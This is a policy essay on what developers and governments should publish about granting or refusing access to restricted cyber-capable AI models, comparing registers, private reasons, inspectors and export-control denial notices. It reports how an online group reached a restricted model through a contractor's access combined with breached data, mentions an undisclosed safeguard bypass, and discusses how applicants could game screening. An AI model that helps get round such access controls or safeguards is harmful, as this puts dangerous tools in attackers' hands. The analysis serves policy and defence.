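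Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's penalty cutoff for press releases as a natural experiment. An employer with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but only the second gets a press release. Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other nearby workplaces in the same industry. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so employers had no obvious way to aim for a penalty just below it.

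After an OSHA press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries fell too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, reports smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gave a lower figure of at least 40. The number depends on how it is calculated, but the effect is large on either estimate.

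Employers seem to have feared the publicity more than the fines. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers had said this about their clients. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations.

But the press releases improved safety only where labour unions were strong. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) explains that bad publicity probably gave workers more power to make demands, and that unions helped them use it. Publicising AI misuse would likewise need an audience that could act on it. Hospitals could drop a contractor that had abused its access, but an access holder that sells nothing to the public might not care.

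The OSHA study is much better evidence for publishing misuse than for publishing refusals. The poultry plant had broken mandatory rules, and other plants that read the story could check their own guardrails. The firm that tests hospital networks was refused access without having broken any rule, and a bare notice of that refusal would not tell other firms what to fix.

Employers also can't opt out of OSHA's rules, so the easiest way for them to avoid a press release is to make the workplace safer. Someone seeking access to an AI model can avoid a published refusal by not applying, so the fear of publicity that improved safety in factories could shrink an access programme without making anyone more honest.

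Some refusals do resemble violations, such as when an applicant submits a forged certificate or a holder loses access for reselling it. OSHA publicised only cases above a threshold of seriousness, after an inspector had recorded the violations. A developer could likewise publicise forgery and serious misuse after letting the accused firm reply, and leave out firms refused only because they lacked a certificate.

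## What published decisions tell attackers and dishonest applicants

Anything a decider publishes to keep itself and its holders honest also reaches people who want to misuse the model. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave this problem its usual name and listed some thirty types, but it does not estimate how common or serious they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. The list can therefore help identify possible dangers of publishing, but it is not an argument for withholding anything.

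Four of his types matter most for access decisions. An enemy hazard arises when information makes an adversary stronger, as when a burglar learns where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, including the knowledge that something can be done. An attention hazard comes from pointing to a dangerous possibility that was already public. Attackers have many options, so it helps them to learn which ones are promising.

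### What each part gives away

If a developer's published rule is to restrict every model that can turn a suspected software flaw into a working attack, outsiders can infer that each restricted model probably has this ability. But they usually know far more already. Anthropic publicly described its Mythos model as better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. A threshold stated in general terms would add almost nothing to this. An exact score would reveal more, and a developer could use it to tune a model to fall just under the threshold. The US government classifies its own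 threshold.

The application remains the most sensitive part, and very little of it is public.

The main hazard of publishing grants is that attackers learn whose accounts are worth stealing. Suppose 100 of 5,000 security firms have access to a cyber model. An attacker who picks firms at random has to break into about 50 to find one with access. With a public register, the attacker can start with a firm that has it. The register adds the most risk for small firms that attackers might otherwise never have heard of.

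The names of access holders also become public without a register. Two days after Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June without naming the new members, the Korean site Newsway reported that SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, had joined. Kang (2026), in *SKT, '프로젝트 글래스윙' 합류*, also listed Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix and the government's internet security agency. After the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos had kept the preview version and that the EU's cybersecurity agency had lost it. A register would reveal little about holders like these and would mostly expose those that had kept quiet.

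Conditions that apply to everyone, such as Anthropic's user limits, are already public and help attackers very little. Conditions for a single holder can be much more dangerous to publish. For example, a list of the holders that Anthropic has exempted from data retention would show attackers which accounts Anthropic is least able to examine after a theft.

An attacker learns little from a published refusal, because thousands of firms that never applied also lack the strongest tools. A published withdrawal is even less useful to a thief choosing a target, because the account no longer has anything worth stealing.

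Of the parts of a published decision, the reasons vary most in how much they help attackers and dishonest applicants. "You sent one certificate and we require two" reveals nothing beyond the published rule. "Your staff accounts have no two-step login" shows attackers how to get in. Other reasons reveal how reviewers catch lies. If a decision mentions that two supposedly separate applicants shared a telephone number, a forger who reads it will use two numbers next time. OpenAI refuses to explain failed verification checks even to the applicant, which makes sense when the explanation would reveal how reviewers catch lies, but not when a document is missing.

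A decider that blocks a whole model can state its general concern without revealing the details. In June, Anthropic disclosed that the government seemed to be worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it did not describe the technique. Readers learned that a bypass existed. This was only a small idea hazard, because Anthropic also suspected that no developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass.

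Published totals give attackers almost nothing to act on. A malicious applicant who knows that a developer approves 90 per cent of applications has some idea of the odds but doesn't know how to improve them.

### How harmless facts combine

A decider that checks each fact separately can still reveal a name, because facts that identify no one alone can do so together. Suppose a register withholds the names of 400 holders but gives each one's region, main type of client and size. There are ten regions, five types of client and eight sizes. If the firms are spread evenly, the region narrows the list to 40, the type of client to eight, and the size to one. The Navy complained of this kind of problem with documents on the Erwin nuclear plant.

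The SK Telecom case shows how this can happen without a published register. On 15 June the Washington Post, citing two unnamed White House officials, reported that a Korean carrier's inclusion in Anthropic's expanded programme had influenced the US export controls, but did not name the carrier. *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹* (Seo, 2026) reports that all three Korean carriers distanced themselves from the story the next day, and that SK Telecom denied any link to China. But SK Telecom had recently announced its access to Mythos, so attention settled on it, according to Taiwan's TechNews (*擴大名單惹怒華府？*, 2026). By 19 June the press was naming the company, and *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (James, 2026) reported that it had lost its access days before the government's order.

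SK Telecom's announcement of its access was good publicity at the time, and the Post had left out the company's name, but readers could identify it by combining the two. The harm was suspicion rather than a cyberattack, and SK Telecom had chosen to disclose its access. Still, a decider would have had trouble preventing this. Anthropic can control what it puts in a register, but not what access holders announce, what officials tell reporters, or what a hospital writes in a public contract.

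The decider can't easily promise access holders that an anonymous entry will stay anonymous, because later entries may reveal whom it describes. Broad categories and delayed publication help, but the decider also has to consider the entries as a set.

### What attackers have done so far

The best documented leak of access to a restricted model began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since that day. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group combined that person's access with information from a data breach at another company. Anthropic found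 no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems. The group reportedly avoided using the model for attacks, perhaps to avoid notice.

This case supports the worry about combining facts, since neither the contractor's access nor the old breach seems to have been enough alone. It gives much less support to the worry about lists of holders, because one of the group's members already worked for a contractor, so the group had no need to look for one to attack.

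David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because the roughly 40 companies with access probably employed thousands of people who could use the model. He added that the risk grows with each organisation Anthropic admits. That is a reason to admit fewer organisations or check their staff better, and it is equally strong whether or not the organisations' names are public.

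Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck described something closer to an attention hazard when he told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's message about the model was "effectively a challenge" to outsiders to get in. The group's motives aren't public, but the timing fits this explanation. Bostrom similarly notes that an adversary who sees somebody trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. The decision-maker can't avoid this by publishing less about who has access, because the restriction itself draws attention to the model. The restriction would also be hard to keep secret once the first applicant had been refused.

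Attackers target the kinds of people who receive access. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting A Taste Of Your Own Medicine* (2024) describes a campaign that sent deceptive emails to thousands of academic researchers and planted malicious code in the sort of tools security professionals download. The attackers collected more than 390,000 login details. They targeted whole professions and had no register to work from, because the campaign took place before the current access programmes existed. A register might add little risk, since security researchers are already under attack, or it might let the same attackers concentrate on the hundred people who matter most.

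None of these cases shows attackers choosing a target from a published list of holders. That is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe, since Anthropic has named only a few large companies, and OpenAI's partners are mostly firms that attackers would pursue anyway. Publication could still plausibly endanger small, unknown holders, but nobody has measured that risk.

### When faking pays

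Dishonest applicants want to know how to pass, which is a different problem from theft. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from research showing that children from homes with more books do better at school. A school could choose its pupils by the number of books at home, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books.

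In one model, a player called Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their characteristics. The other player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change those characteristics at a cost. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original characteristics. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection is worth −1, so Contestant changes characteristics to gain acceptance only if the change costs less than 2. In other words, an applicant fakes a signal when faking it costs less than access is worth.

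The model shows that a decider can sometimes publish its rule and still choose well. Suppose the school wants families that own more than 100 books, each book costs 1, and a place is worth 50. If the school announces a minimum of 100, every family with more than 50 books will buy enough to reach it. If it announces 150, only the families it wants will find it worthwhile to reach the minimum. But a family with 120 books has to buy 30 useless ones, and Jury has no reason in the model to avoid this waste, since it scores points only for correct decisions.

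Hardt and colleagues prove that a decider can get close to the best possible accuracy in this way for a broad class of costs, such as the price of books. For costs in general, they show that even a nearly best rule can be too hard to compute. They also tested the method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the researchers had estimated the spammers' costs imperfectly.

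Hardt and colleagues do not treat secrecy as a dependable alternative, because a rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from the results. They accept, though, that a decider may need secrecy to perform well on some problems. Access programmes can be probed this way. Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days, so somebody with several shell companies could submit slightly different applications and compare the answers, or take what they learned to another developer. An honest firm can't easily do the same, because it has one identity and one set of documents. Reviewers can look for applications that resemble each other, but the rules will stay secret longest from people who apply once, and most of those are honest.

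### Cheap signals and checked ones

The danger of publishing a rule depends on what applicants must provide to meet it. OpenAI may ask organisations to describe their security abilities and the defensive work they want to do. A criminal can write that description in an afternoon, and can produce a website, a list of services or an unverified client reference with little more effort.

Reviewers can check other signals against records kept by someone other than the applicant. They can ask the body that issues a certificate whether the tester holds it, look up a company's registration date, or search for a tester's name in the public catalogue of software flaws. To pass these checks, an applicant who lacks the qualification has to tamper with the outside record, steal a real person's identity, or earn the qualification.

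People already use fraudulent accounts in large numbers to reach AI models. Anthropic claims that Chinese AI companies used thousands of them to send requests to Claude, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and two co-authors, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who forward their customers' requests to American models through accounts registered abroad. These cases involve publicly available models, whose developers check users much less than they would for Mythos. But they show that false accounts are cheap enough to trade in, and that an approved user willing to rent out its access would find buyers.

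Even a checked signal may test the wrong thing. A certificate proves that its holder can break into systems, but a talented criminal can do that too. A better signal requires a malicious applicant to give up more than an honest one. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer who can avoid detection by deleting the link to harmful software, which makes the message useless. An access programme can get a similar effect by requiring the owner of a system to confirm each test, or by keeping records of use. These measures take a little of an honest tester's time or privacy but remove most of an attacker's reason for wanting the model.

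The decider can also check some applications thoroughly after the rest of the process. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that this field has neglected audit risk. Let V be the value of access to a dishonest applicant, C the cost of faking the evidence, q the chance that a check exposes the fake, and F what the applicant then loses. Faking pays if

(1 − q)V > C + qF.

Suppose access is worth 100 and faking the evidence to get it costs 10. An established firm that would lose 400 if exposed stops faking once the chance of exposure reaches 18 per cent. A shell company that would lose only 20 keeps going until the chance reaches 75 per cent. An intelligence service that values access at 10,000 would carry on until exposure was almost certain. For given values, these thresholds are the same whether or not the rule is public. Publication mainly lowers the cost of faking,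 because applicants no longer waste money faking the wrong evidence, and that matters most when the checks are weak.

### A thousand honest applicants and twenty malicious ones

To compare the harms of secrecy with those of gaming the criteria, suppose 1,020 firms apply for access, 1,000 of them honest and 20 malicious. The decider can keep its criteria secret, publish criteria that ask for easily faked evidence, or publish criteria and check the evidence against outside records.

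| Criteria | Honest firms refused | Malicious firms admitted | Malicious share of holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 150 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Published, cheap to fake | 50 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Published and verified | 70 | 5 | 0.5% |

When the criteria are secret, many honest firms fail because they left out a document they could easily have sent. Publishing the criteria lets 100 of them pass, but eight more malicious firms learn what to fake. If reviewers verify that applicants meet the criteria, most of the fakes fail, but so do twenty honest firms, perhaps because the body that issued their certificates doesn't answer reviewers' letters.

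Replacing secret criteria with published ones that are easy to meet therefore spares 100 honest firms and admits eight more malicious ones, or 12.5 honest firms spared for each malicious one admitted. Replacing them with published and verified criteria spares 80 honest firms and admits one more malicious firm, a ratio more than six times as high.

Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. If refusing an honest firm does 1 unit of harm and admitting a malicious one does k, the total harm is 150 + 4k under secret criteria, 50 + 12k under easily met published criteria, and 70 + 5k under verified published criteria. The easily met criteria are best if k is below about 3, the verified ones are best between 3 and 80, and secrecy is best above 80.

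This comparison overstates the benefit of publication, because the verified criteria are both verified and published, and the decider could verify evidence without publishing anything. Suppose verified but secret criteria would refuse 160 honest firms and admit two malicious ones. Publishing them would then spare 90 honest firms and admit three more malicious ones, a ratio of 30 to one. Publication still looks good unless k is above 30, but much of the 80-to-one ratio came from verification.

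The mix of applicants also matters. If there were 200 malicious firms instead of 20, behaving the same way, the original exchange rates would fall to 100 honest firms for 80 malicious ones with easily faked criteria, and 80 for 10 with verified criteria. Publishing easily faked criteria would then do more harm than good in almost any programme, and publishing verified criteria would be worthwhile only if k was below 8.

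A realistic k varies with the level of access. A model that mainly helps people analyse malicious software would do limited harm in the wrong hands, and refusing dozens of honest defenders could easily be worse. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might justify a k in the thousands, and with these numbers it is better to keep the criteria secret as well as verify the evidence. Programmes at that level also tend to have fewer applicants, so reviewers can speak to each one, and secrecy does less harm to those who are honest.

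The real figures may be quite different, and only the developers could estimate them. OpenAI or Anthropic could thoroughly review a random sample of refusals and count the mistakes. They could also publish detailed criteria for the lowest level first and see whether the share of forged evidence rises. Until somebody does this, the claim that publishing criteria would help criminals more than honest applicants is a guess.

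### Who bears the cost of a secret rule

People who defend secret criteria usually count the malicious applicants they keep out and overlook the honest ones who guess wrong. The honest ones are easier to find in public. Alenezi, who looks for software flaws through a Saudi reward programme, wrote in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the identity check for Trusted Access kept failing and restarting. Another user replied that registering had worked on an Apple phone after problems on Windows and Android. If the device was the cause, Alenezi could have had perfect documents and never learned what was wrong.

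In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user whom OpenAI had already approved lost access in July because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. OpenAI's email gave that reason and explained how to regain access, but the user then got stuck at verification, and support could not help. This is the user's own report, and some of the trouble looks like a software fault. Publishing the criteria would help refused applicants tell such a fault from a deliberate refusal.

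Secrecy hurts large organisations less because they have lawyers and contacts who can ask about the criteria. Just Security expects smaller companies to struggle under the White House's "trusted partner" test. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 honest firms in the example are large and 800 are small. If secret criteria refused 10 large firms and 140 small ones, the refusal rates would be 5 per cent and 17.5 per cent. If published and verified criteria refused 8 large firms and 62 small ones, the rates would be 4 per cent and just under 8 per cent.

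The gap would narrow but not close, because some small firms would still struggle with verification. An eight-person company may be unable to afford accreditation, and a tester in a country without a searchable company register may have no outside record for a reviewer to check. A decider can reduce this problem by accepting several kinds of proof, as Anthropic does for established testing firms. Each additional kind also gives forgers another option, so the decider should add only those it can check equally well.

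A company can publish what evidence applicants must send without publishing how reviewers test it. An honest firm needs to know that it must have two certified testers. Knowing which databases reviewers search, or what patterns look suspicious to them, would not help that firm but would greatly help a forger. The two can't be separated when the requirement is itself a judgement, such as OpenAI's assessment of whether an applicant can strengthen security more widely. Reviewers can't easily verify that and applicants can't prepare for it, so its vagueness may keep out small honest firms as much as criminals.

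## What publishing a refusal costs between states

Publicly refusing an eight-person testing firm mostly hurts the firm. Publicity can also hurt the decider's own country if the refused applicant is a foreign agency or a company that a foreign government cares about.

### The diplomatic argument

Suppose an American developer turns down an access request from a friendly country's cybersecurity agency because it doubts the agency can keep its accounts secure. If only the agency knows, its officials can tighten their security and ask again. If the refusal is public, newspapers in that country report that the Americans don't trust it, the opposition demands a response, and a minister who could have ignored a private refusal may shut American firms out of a contract.

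Fear of such a quarrel can also change the decision. Suppose officials see a 10 per cent chance that a foreign buyer will misuse a model, and misuse would do harm worth 500. The expected harm is 50 and the benefit of admitting the buyer is 30, so officials should refuse. But if a public refusal would cause a quarrel that does harm worth 40, admitting the buyer becomes the easier choice, because its net harm is only 20. If the chance of misuse were 30 per cent, the expected harm would be 150 and officials would still refuse. Publicity therefore distorts only the doubtful cases. Officials could also avoid the choice by leaving the application unanswered, which a register of refusals would not show.

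### Countries that governments name openly

Governments sometimes publicly name those they won't supply. The European Union (EU) imposes arms embargoes, which the Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports describes as general prohibitions on granting licences for the countries concerned. The EU also shows its sanctions on a public map. The United States publicly names the foreign companies on its Entity List. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), an association of 48 governments that export nuclear goods, names North Korea in its public account of its work and notes that United Nations resolutions prohibit supplying that country with anything the group controls.

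These examples show that a government can sometimes name a country without too much diplomatic harm, but they are the easiest cases. An embargo usually follows a public event, such as a war or a nuclear test, so announcing it reveals little about what other governments think. Many countries often impose it together, so the target has no single government to punish. A single refused licence, however, may concern a friendly army whose supplier has a bad record, and publishing it would reveal something new and unwelcome.

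Publicly refusing a rival does less diplomatic damage than publicly refusing an ally. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the Trump administration has considered using the Entity List against Chinese AI models and issuing an advisory to discourage their use. Relations with China were already bad, so the United States had less to lose from these measures than it would from publicly refusing Germany or Japan.

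European governments also publish refusals that concern friendly countries, but only as numbers. Their annual report gives the number of arms licences refused for each destination and category of weapon. The report is in its 27th edition, which is some evidence that countries tolerate this kind of publicity. The diplomatic argument is therefore much stronger against publishing named cases than against publishing totals by country.

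Refusal totals can mislead, though. The Council of the European Union warns that defence companies usually don't apply when they expect a refusal, so a low total doesn't show that policy towards a country is lenient. A friendly country with six refusals can look less trusted than an embargoed one with none. For dual-use goods, EU member states authorised exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024 and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). These figures don't give a refusal rate, because one is a value in euros and the other is a number of transactions.

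### How governments share refusals privately

A refusal achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods from another country. Governments that keep refusals from the public therefore tell each other about them through denial notices.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after a country without nuclear weapons exploded a nuclear device in 1974, showing that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be misused. In 1992 its members agreed to notify each other when they refused to export dual-use equipment, and to consult the member that had refused before approving a similar transfer. The *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) also tell members to consider whether anyone has refused the same end user before. Another of the group's guidelines urges restraint in the most sensitive exports to a state if more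 than one member has issued refusal notices about organisations on its territory. Refusing a company can therefore count against its whole country, even if the refusal is never published.

The Australia Group does similar work for goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Under its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a member consults before licensing an export "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused. An export is essentially identical if it would send the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment of the same or similar specification, to the same recipient.

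The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, and its *Basic Documents* (2015) list 41 member states, including Russia and the United States. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a member should report each refusal to the others within 60 days. The notice gives the goods and quantity, the names and addresses of the buyer, any middlemen and the final user, the stated use, and the reason for refusing. Members treat all of this as "privileged diplomatic communications". They don't have to consult before approving what another member refused, but must report the approval afterwards.

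The Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008) legally binds member governments to send one another the details of each arms export licence they refuse, with an explanation. If a government wants to approve an essentially identical deal within three years of a refusal, it must first consult the government that refused. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) revised other parts of the rule but left these duties unchanged.

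| Arrangement | Goods | Before approving what a partner refused | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear-related dual-use goods | Consult the partner | Members are encouraged, not required, to share refusals of unlisted goods |
| Australia Group | Goods useful for chemical or biological weapons | Consult the partner | Doesn't cover unlisted goods, or refusals that have expired or been withdrawn |
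| Wassenaar Arrangement | More sensitive dual-use goods | No duty to consult; report the approval within 60 days | Covers refusals from the last three years |
| European Union | Arms, and dual-use goods for foreign armed or security forces | Consult the partner, and explain any approval in detail | Covers refusals from the last three years |

In all four arrangements each government still makes its own decision. None of them gives the government that refused first a veto.

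Governments keep refusals secret to protect commercial interests and frank discussion, as well as to avoid offending other governments. EU governments promise not to use one another's refusals "for commercial advantage", and the Australia Group requires members to protect commercial confidentiality in their notices. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that keeping its meetings confidential helps members speak more frankly and agree more easily. It admits that countries outside the group have complained about a lack of openness, and answers them by publishing its rules and control lists.

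### One refusal, from notice to consultation

In an invented case, a dealer outside the EU orders 200 thermal cameras from a Danish company and says they are for its country's border police. Danish officials discover that the dealer has previously resold equipment to a militia, so they refuse the licence. If the dealer had only made a formal enquiry, the EU rule would still let Denmark treat a negative answer as a refusal. Denmark records the goods, the dealer, the supposed user and the reason in an online system that other EU governments can read.

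Three months later the dealer orders 200 similar cameras from a Czech company. Czech officials find the Danish entry, so they must consult Denmark before approving the sale. The Danes explain what they know about the militia. The Czech government may decide that the evidence is weak and approve the sale anyway, but it must then send Denmark a detailed explanation. It must not use the notice to help its own company win the order. Refusing is usually easier, and the dealer then loses its second supplier without any public mention of its country.

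The dealer can still try to get round the notice. It could order through a new company under another name, although a careful official might recognise the address. It could also wait three years, or go to a supplier in another Wassenaar country. If the cameras are on the list of more sensitive goods, officials there should have received a notice too, but they could approve the sale and report it later. A supplier outside all these arrangements would have no notice to check.

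The system also harms a dealer that Denmark has wrongly accused. Private sharing spares the dealer a public label but spreads the mistake to other states. The Czech refusal may rest on a Danish notice that the dealer has never seen. The dealer can contest the Danish refusal if Danish law allows, but it may not know why the Czech Republic refused.

### European and allied requests for Mythos

The first dispute over a foreign agency's access to a restricted model began with a request to a company. Anthropic did not include ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that the European Commission then negotiated with Anthropic for weeks and that ENISA gained access on 1 June. Press reports support the outcome, but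 the account of the negotiations comes from Wondrasek.

According to Wondrasek, ENISA had to show Anthropic that it met the company's security requirements, because no EU law obliged Anthropic to give it access. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act does let the Commission's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. Both accounts can be right, because a regulator inspecting a model is different from an agency using it to find flaws in European software.

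Wondrasek adds that Britain's AI safety institute already had trusted status while ENISA was waiting. The press also reported that NATO and South Korea's internet security agency had access. None of these names came from a published list of governments, so other allies could not tell whether Anthropic had turned them down or never considered them. Publishing a grant can also cause offence, because a government that learns its neighbour has access will ask why it doesn't.

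The US bar on foreign nationals ended ENISA's access eleven days after the agency was admitted. Wondrasek reports that French politicians from the far right to the far left called this proof that Europe could not depend on foreign companies. RUSI expects the episode to strengthen demands for European-made models and to push poorer countries towards freely downloadable ones, many of them Chinese. It also notes that European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit that month without a conclusive result.

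Keeping the Commerce Department's letter unpublished did little to prevent the quarrel, because a ban on every foreigner offends people whether or not they can read it. RUSI complains that the United States decides access by criteria "that no one outside can see", and a public rule would have answered part of that complaint. An ally might have disliked the published security requirements, but it would have known what to do about them. The diplomatic case for keeping refusals private therefore does not support keeping the rule private.

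The August US framework leaves allies with the same problem. Reporters could not establish whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, and in October it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with them. An allied agency that wants access to a new model doesn't know whether to approach the developer or an American official. According to a source quoted by Axios, the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A developer might turn an ally away to avoid annoying the White House, without any official having refused the request.

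The existing system of denial notices would not help much here. Wassenaar members report a refusal only when the refused party is in a non-member state, so an American refusal of a German agency would produce no notice. Lawyers also disagree about whether letting someone use a model on the developer's own servers counts as an export.

### Could laboratories warn each other?

A criminal whom Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI the next day, much as the camera dealer went from Denmark to the Czech Republic. The two companies seem to decide at least partly separately, since a security researcher who was already in Anthropic's programme failed OpenAI's checks. They could still be warning each other privately about serious matters, such as forged certificates.

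Sharing every refusal would harm many honest firms. In the earlier example with published and verified criteria, a developer wrongly refused 70 of 1,000 honest firms and correctly refused 15 of 20 malicious ones. Suppose all 85 refused firms then apply to a second developer that makes mistakes at the same rate, independently of the first. It would refuse about five of the 70 honest firms and admit about four of the 15 malicious ones. If it copied the first developer's refusals instead, it would keep out those four malicious firms but also shut out 65 more honest ones. In practice, copying would shut out fewer additional honest firms, because a small firm without the right certificate would often be refused by both developers anyway.

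Sharing only refusals for apparent forgery would keep out far fewer honest firms. If those refusals made up ten of the 15 malicious cases and two of the 70 honest ones, copying them would keep out two or three malicious firms and about two honest ones.

Competition law probably allows developers to share some warnings, as long as each then decides for itself. In 1925 the US Supreme Court let cement makers exchange information about customers who were ordering more than their contracts entitled them to, because the sellers were protecting themselves against fraud. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice accepted in principle a Spanish register that let lenders check whether a borrower had failed to repay others. Its conditions included that the market was not highly concentrated and that the register did not reveal which lender had supplied the information. Very few companies make the strongest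 AI models, so a shared list of refusals might fail the first condition. With two or three contributors, it would probably also fail the second.

A duty to consult works well between governments but is riskier for companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI discussed whether to serve a particular firm, a court might treat that as an agreement between competitors to boycott a customer. A notice like Wassenaar's, which leaves the recipient free to decide, is easier to defend. Developers could also warn a government agency and let it pass on what the others need to know. The US government already reviews requests for Anthropic's highest level of access, so it may be able to spot an applicant who uses the same forged document twice.

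Under the EU's data protection rules, a tester named in a shared notice could generally ask what a developer holds about them and have errors corrected, but the testing firm would have no such right. A notice that falsely accused the firm of forgery might be defamatory, though many legal systems protect honest warnings between parties with a good reason to share them. The firm would also have to find out that the notice existed before it could challenge it.

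An American lender that rejects someone because of a credit report must say which agency supplied it, and the person can then dispute its contents. A developer that relied on another developer's warning could likewise tell the applicant who issued it, without revealing how anyone detected the forgery.

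## Choosing what to publish, part by part

Publishing one part of a decision can reveal another, so a decider has to choose a whole package. Four packages cover most of the realistic range:

- Under a full register, the decider names everyone it admits and everyone it refuses, with a short reason.
- Under a grants register, it names only the holders.
- Under rules and totals, it publishes its rule and its counts but no names, and tells each refused applicant the reasons privately.
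- Under sealed files, it publishes only how to apply, and an independent inspector may read every file.

### One year of an invented programme

Suppose 1,000 organisations apply in one year to a developer's access programme for a cyber model. The developer admits 640 and refuses 360. Of those refused, 190 sent incomplete evidence, 90 had weak account security, 60 wanted the model for work the programme doesn't cover, and 20 sent documents that looked forged.

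Suppose also that the reviewers favour organisations that already buy the developer's other products. Of the 200 applicants that were existing customers, 150 (75 per cent) got access, compared with 490 (61 per cent) of the other 800.

| Design | Who can detect the favouritism | What an attacker learns | What a refused applicant suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full register | Anyone who can match names to customers | 640 holders and 360 organisations without access | Public naming |
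| Grants register | Almost nobody outside | 640 holders | Exposure to people who know it applied |
| Rules and totals | Nobody outside, unless the totals separate customers from others | The rule, but no names | A private refusal that it can often put right |
| Sealed files | The inspector | Nothing, unless someone breaches the inspector | A private refusal that it may not understand |

A 14-point gap between groups this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, so a journalist with the full register and a list of customers could make a good case. But customers may simply have had better paperwork, and the register wouldn't show whether they did. An inspector could open the 150 files and find, say, that 25 of those customers lacked a document that other applicants had been denied for lacking.

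The developer could reveal the same gap without naming anyone by publishing separate approval rates for customers and everyone else. But it would be unlikely to publish that comparison if it knew the result was embarrassing. An inspector could instead choose the comparisons after the year ends, so reviewers wouldn't know in advance which figures to make look good.

Either register would give attackers the same 640 names, though if 250 holders had already announced their access, only 390 would be new. Sealed files carry a different risk, because an inspector who takes copies away creates a second store of identity documents and client reports. Reading the files on the developer's premises would avoid most of this risk.

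The most troublesome part of a full register is the developer's reasons for its decisions. If the developer includes them, attackers get a list of 90 organisations with weak account security. If it leaves them out, clients can't tell the 20 suspected forgers from the other 340 organisations on the list.

Giving reasons privately to each applicant avoids both problems and also helps the programme. Suppose 130 of the 190 applicants with incomplete evidence would correct it if the developer told them what was missing, but only 50 would guess correctly on their own. Giving reasons would then add 80 qualified defenders. A decider can combine sealed files with private reasons, published rules and totals, and an inspector. For a company's decisions about individual users, that combination looks better than any of the four designs alone. The public would still have to rely on the inspector, who should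 therefore publish findings, such as how many grants broke the rule and how many the developer reversed.

### What the current proposals would disclose

The main American proposals mostly concern decisions to block a whole model. None appears to require a company to publish whom it grants or denies access.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers publication in the most detail. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a renewable 90-day final order.

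The bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals, and decisions that lift an order in whole or in part. The published version could omit sensitive passages if it described the kind of material removed and justified the removal. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders or decisions that refuse to lift an order. Congressional committees would get a copy of every order within three days. For whole models, this is close to a system of published rules with an overseer who sees the file.

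The June controls on Anthropic's models are a useful test of the bill because they lasted only 18 days. As a provisional order, they would have ended before the Secretary had to publish the order. He would have had to publish something on 26 June, when he partly restored access to Mythos 5, but by then Bloomberg had already published the leaked letter. The bill would have helped Congress much more than the public, because the House members who wrote on 18 June to ask which law the Secretary had used would have had the answer by 15 June.

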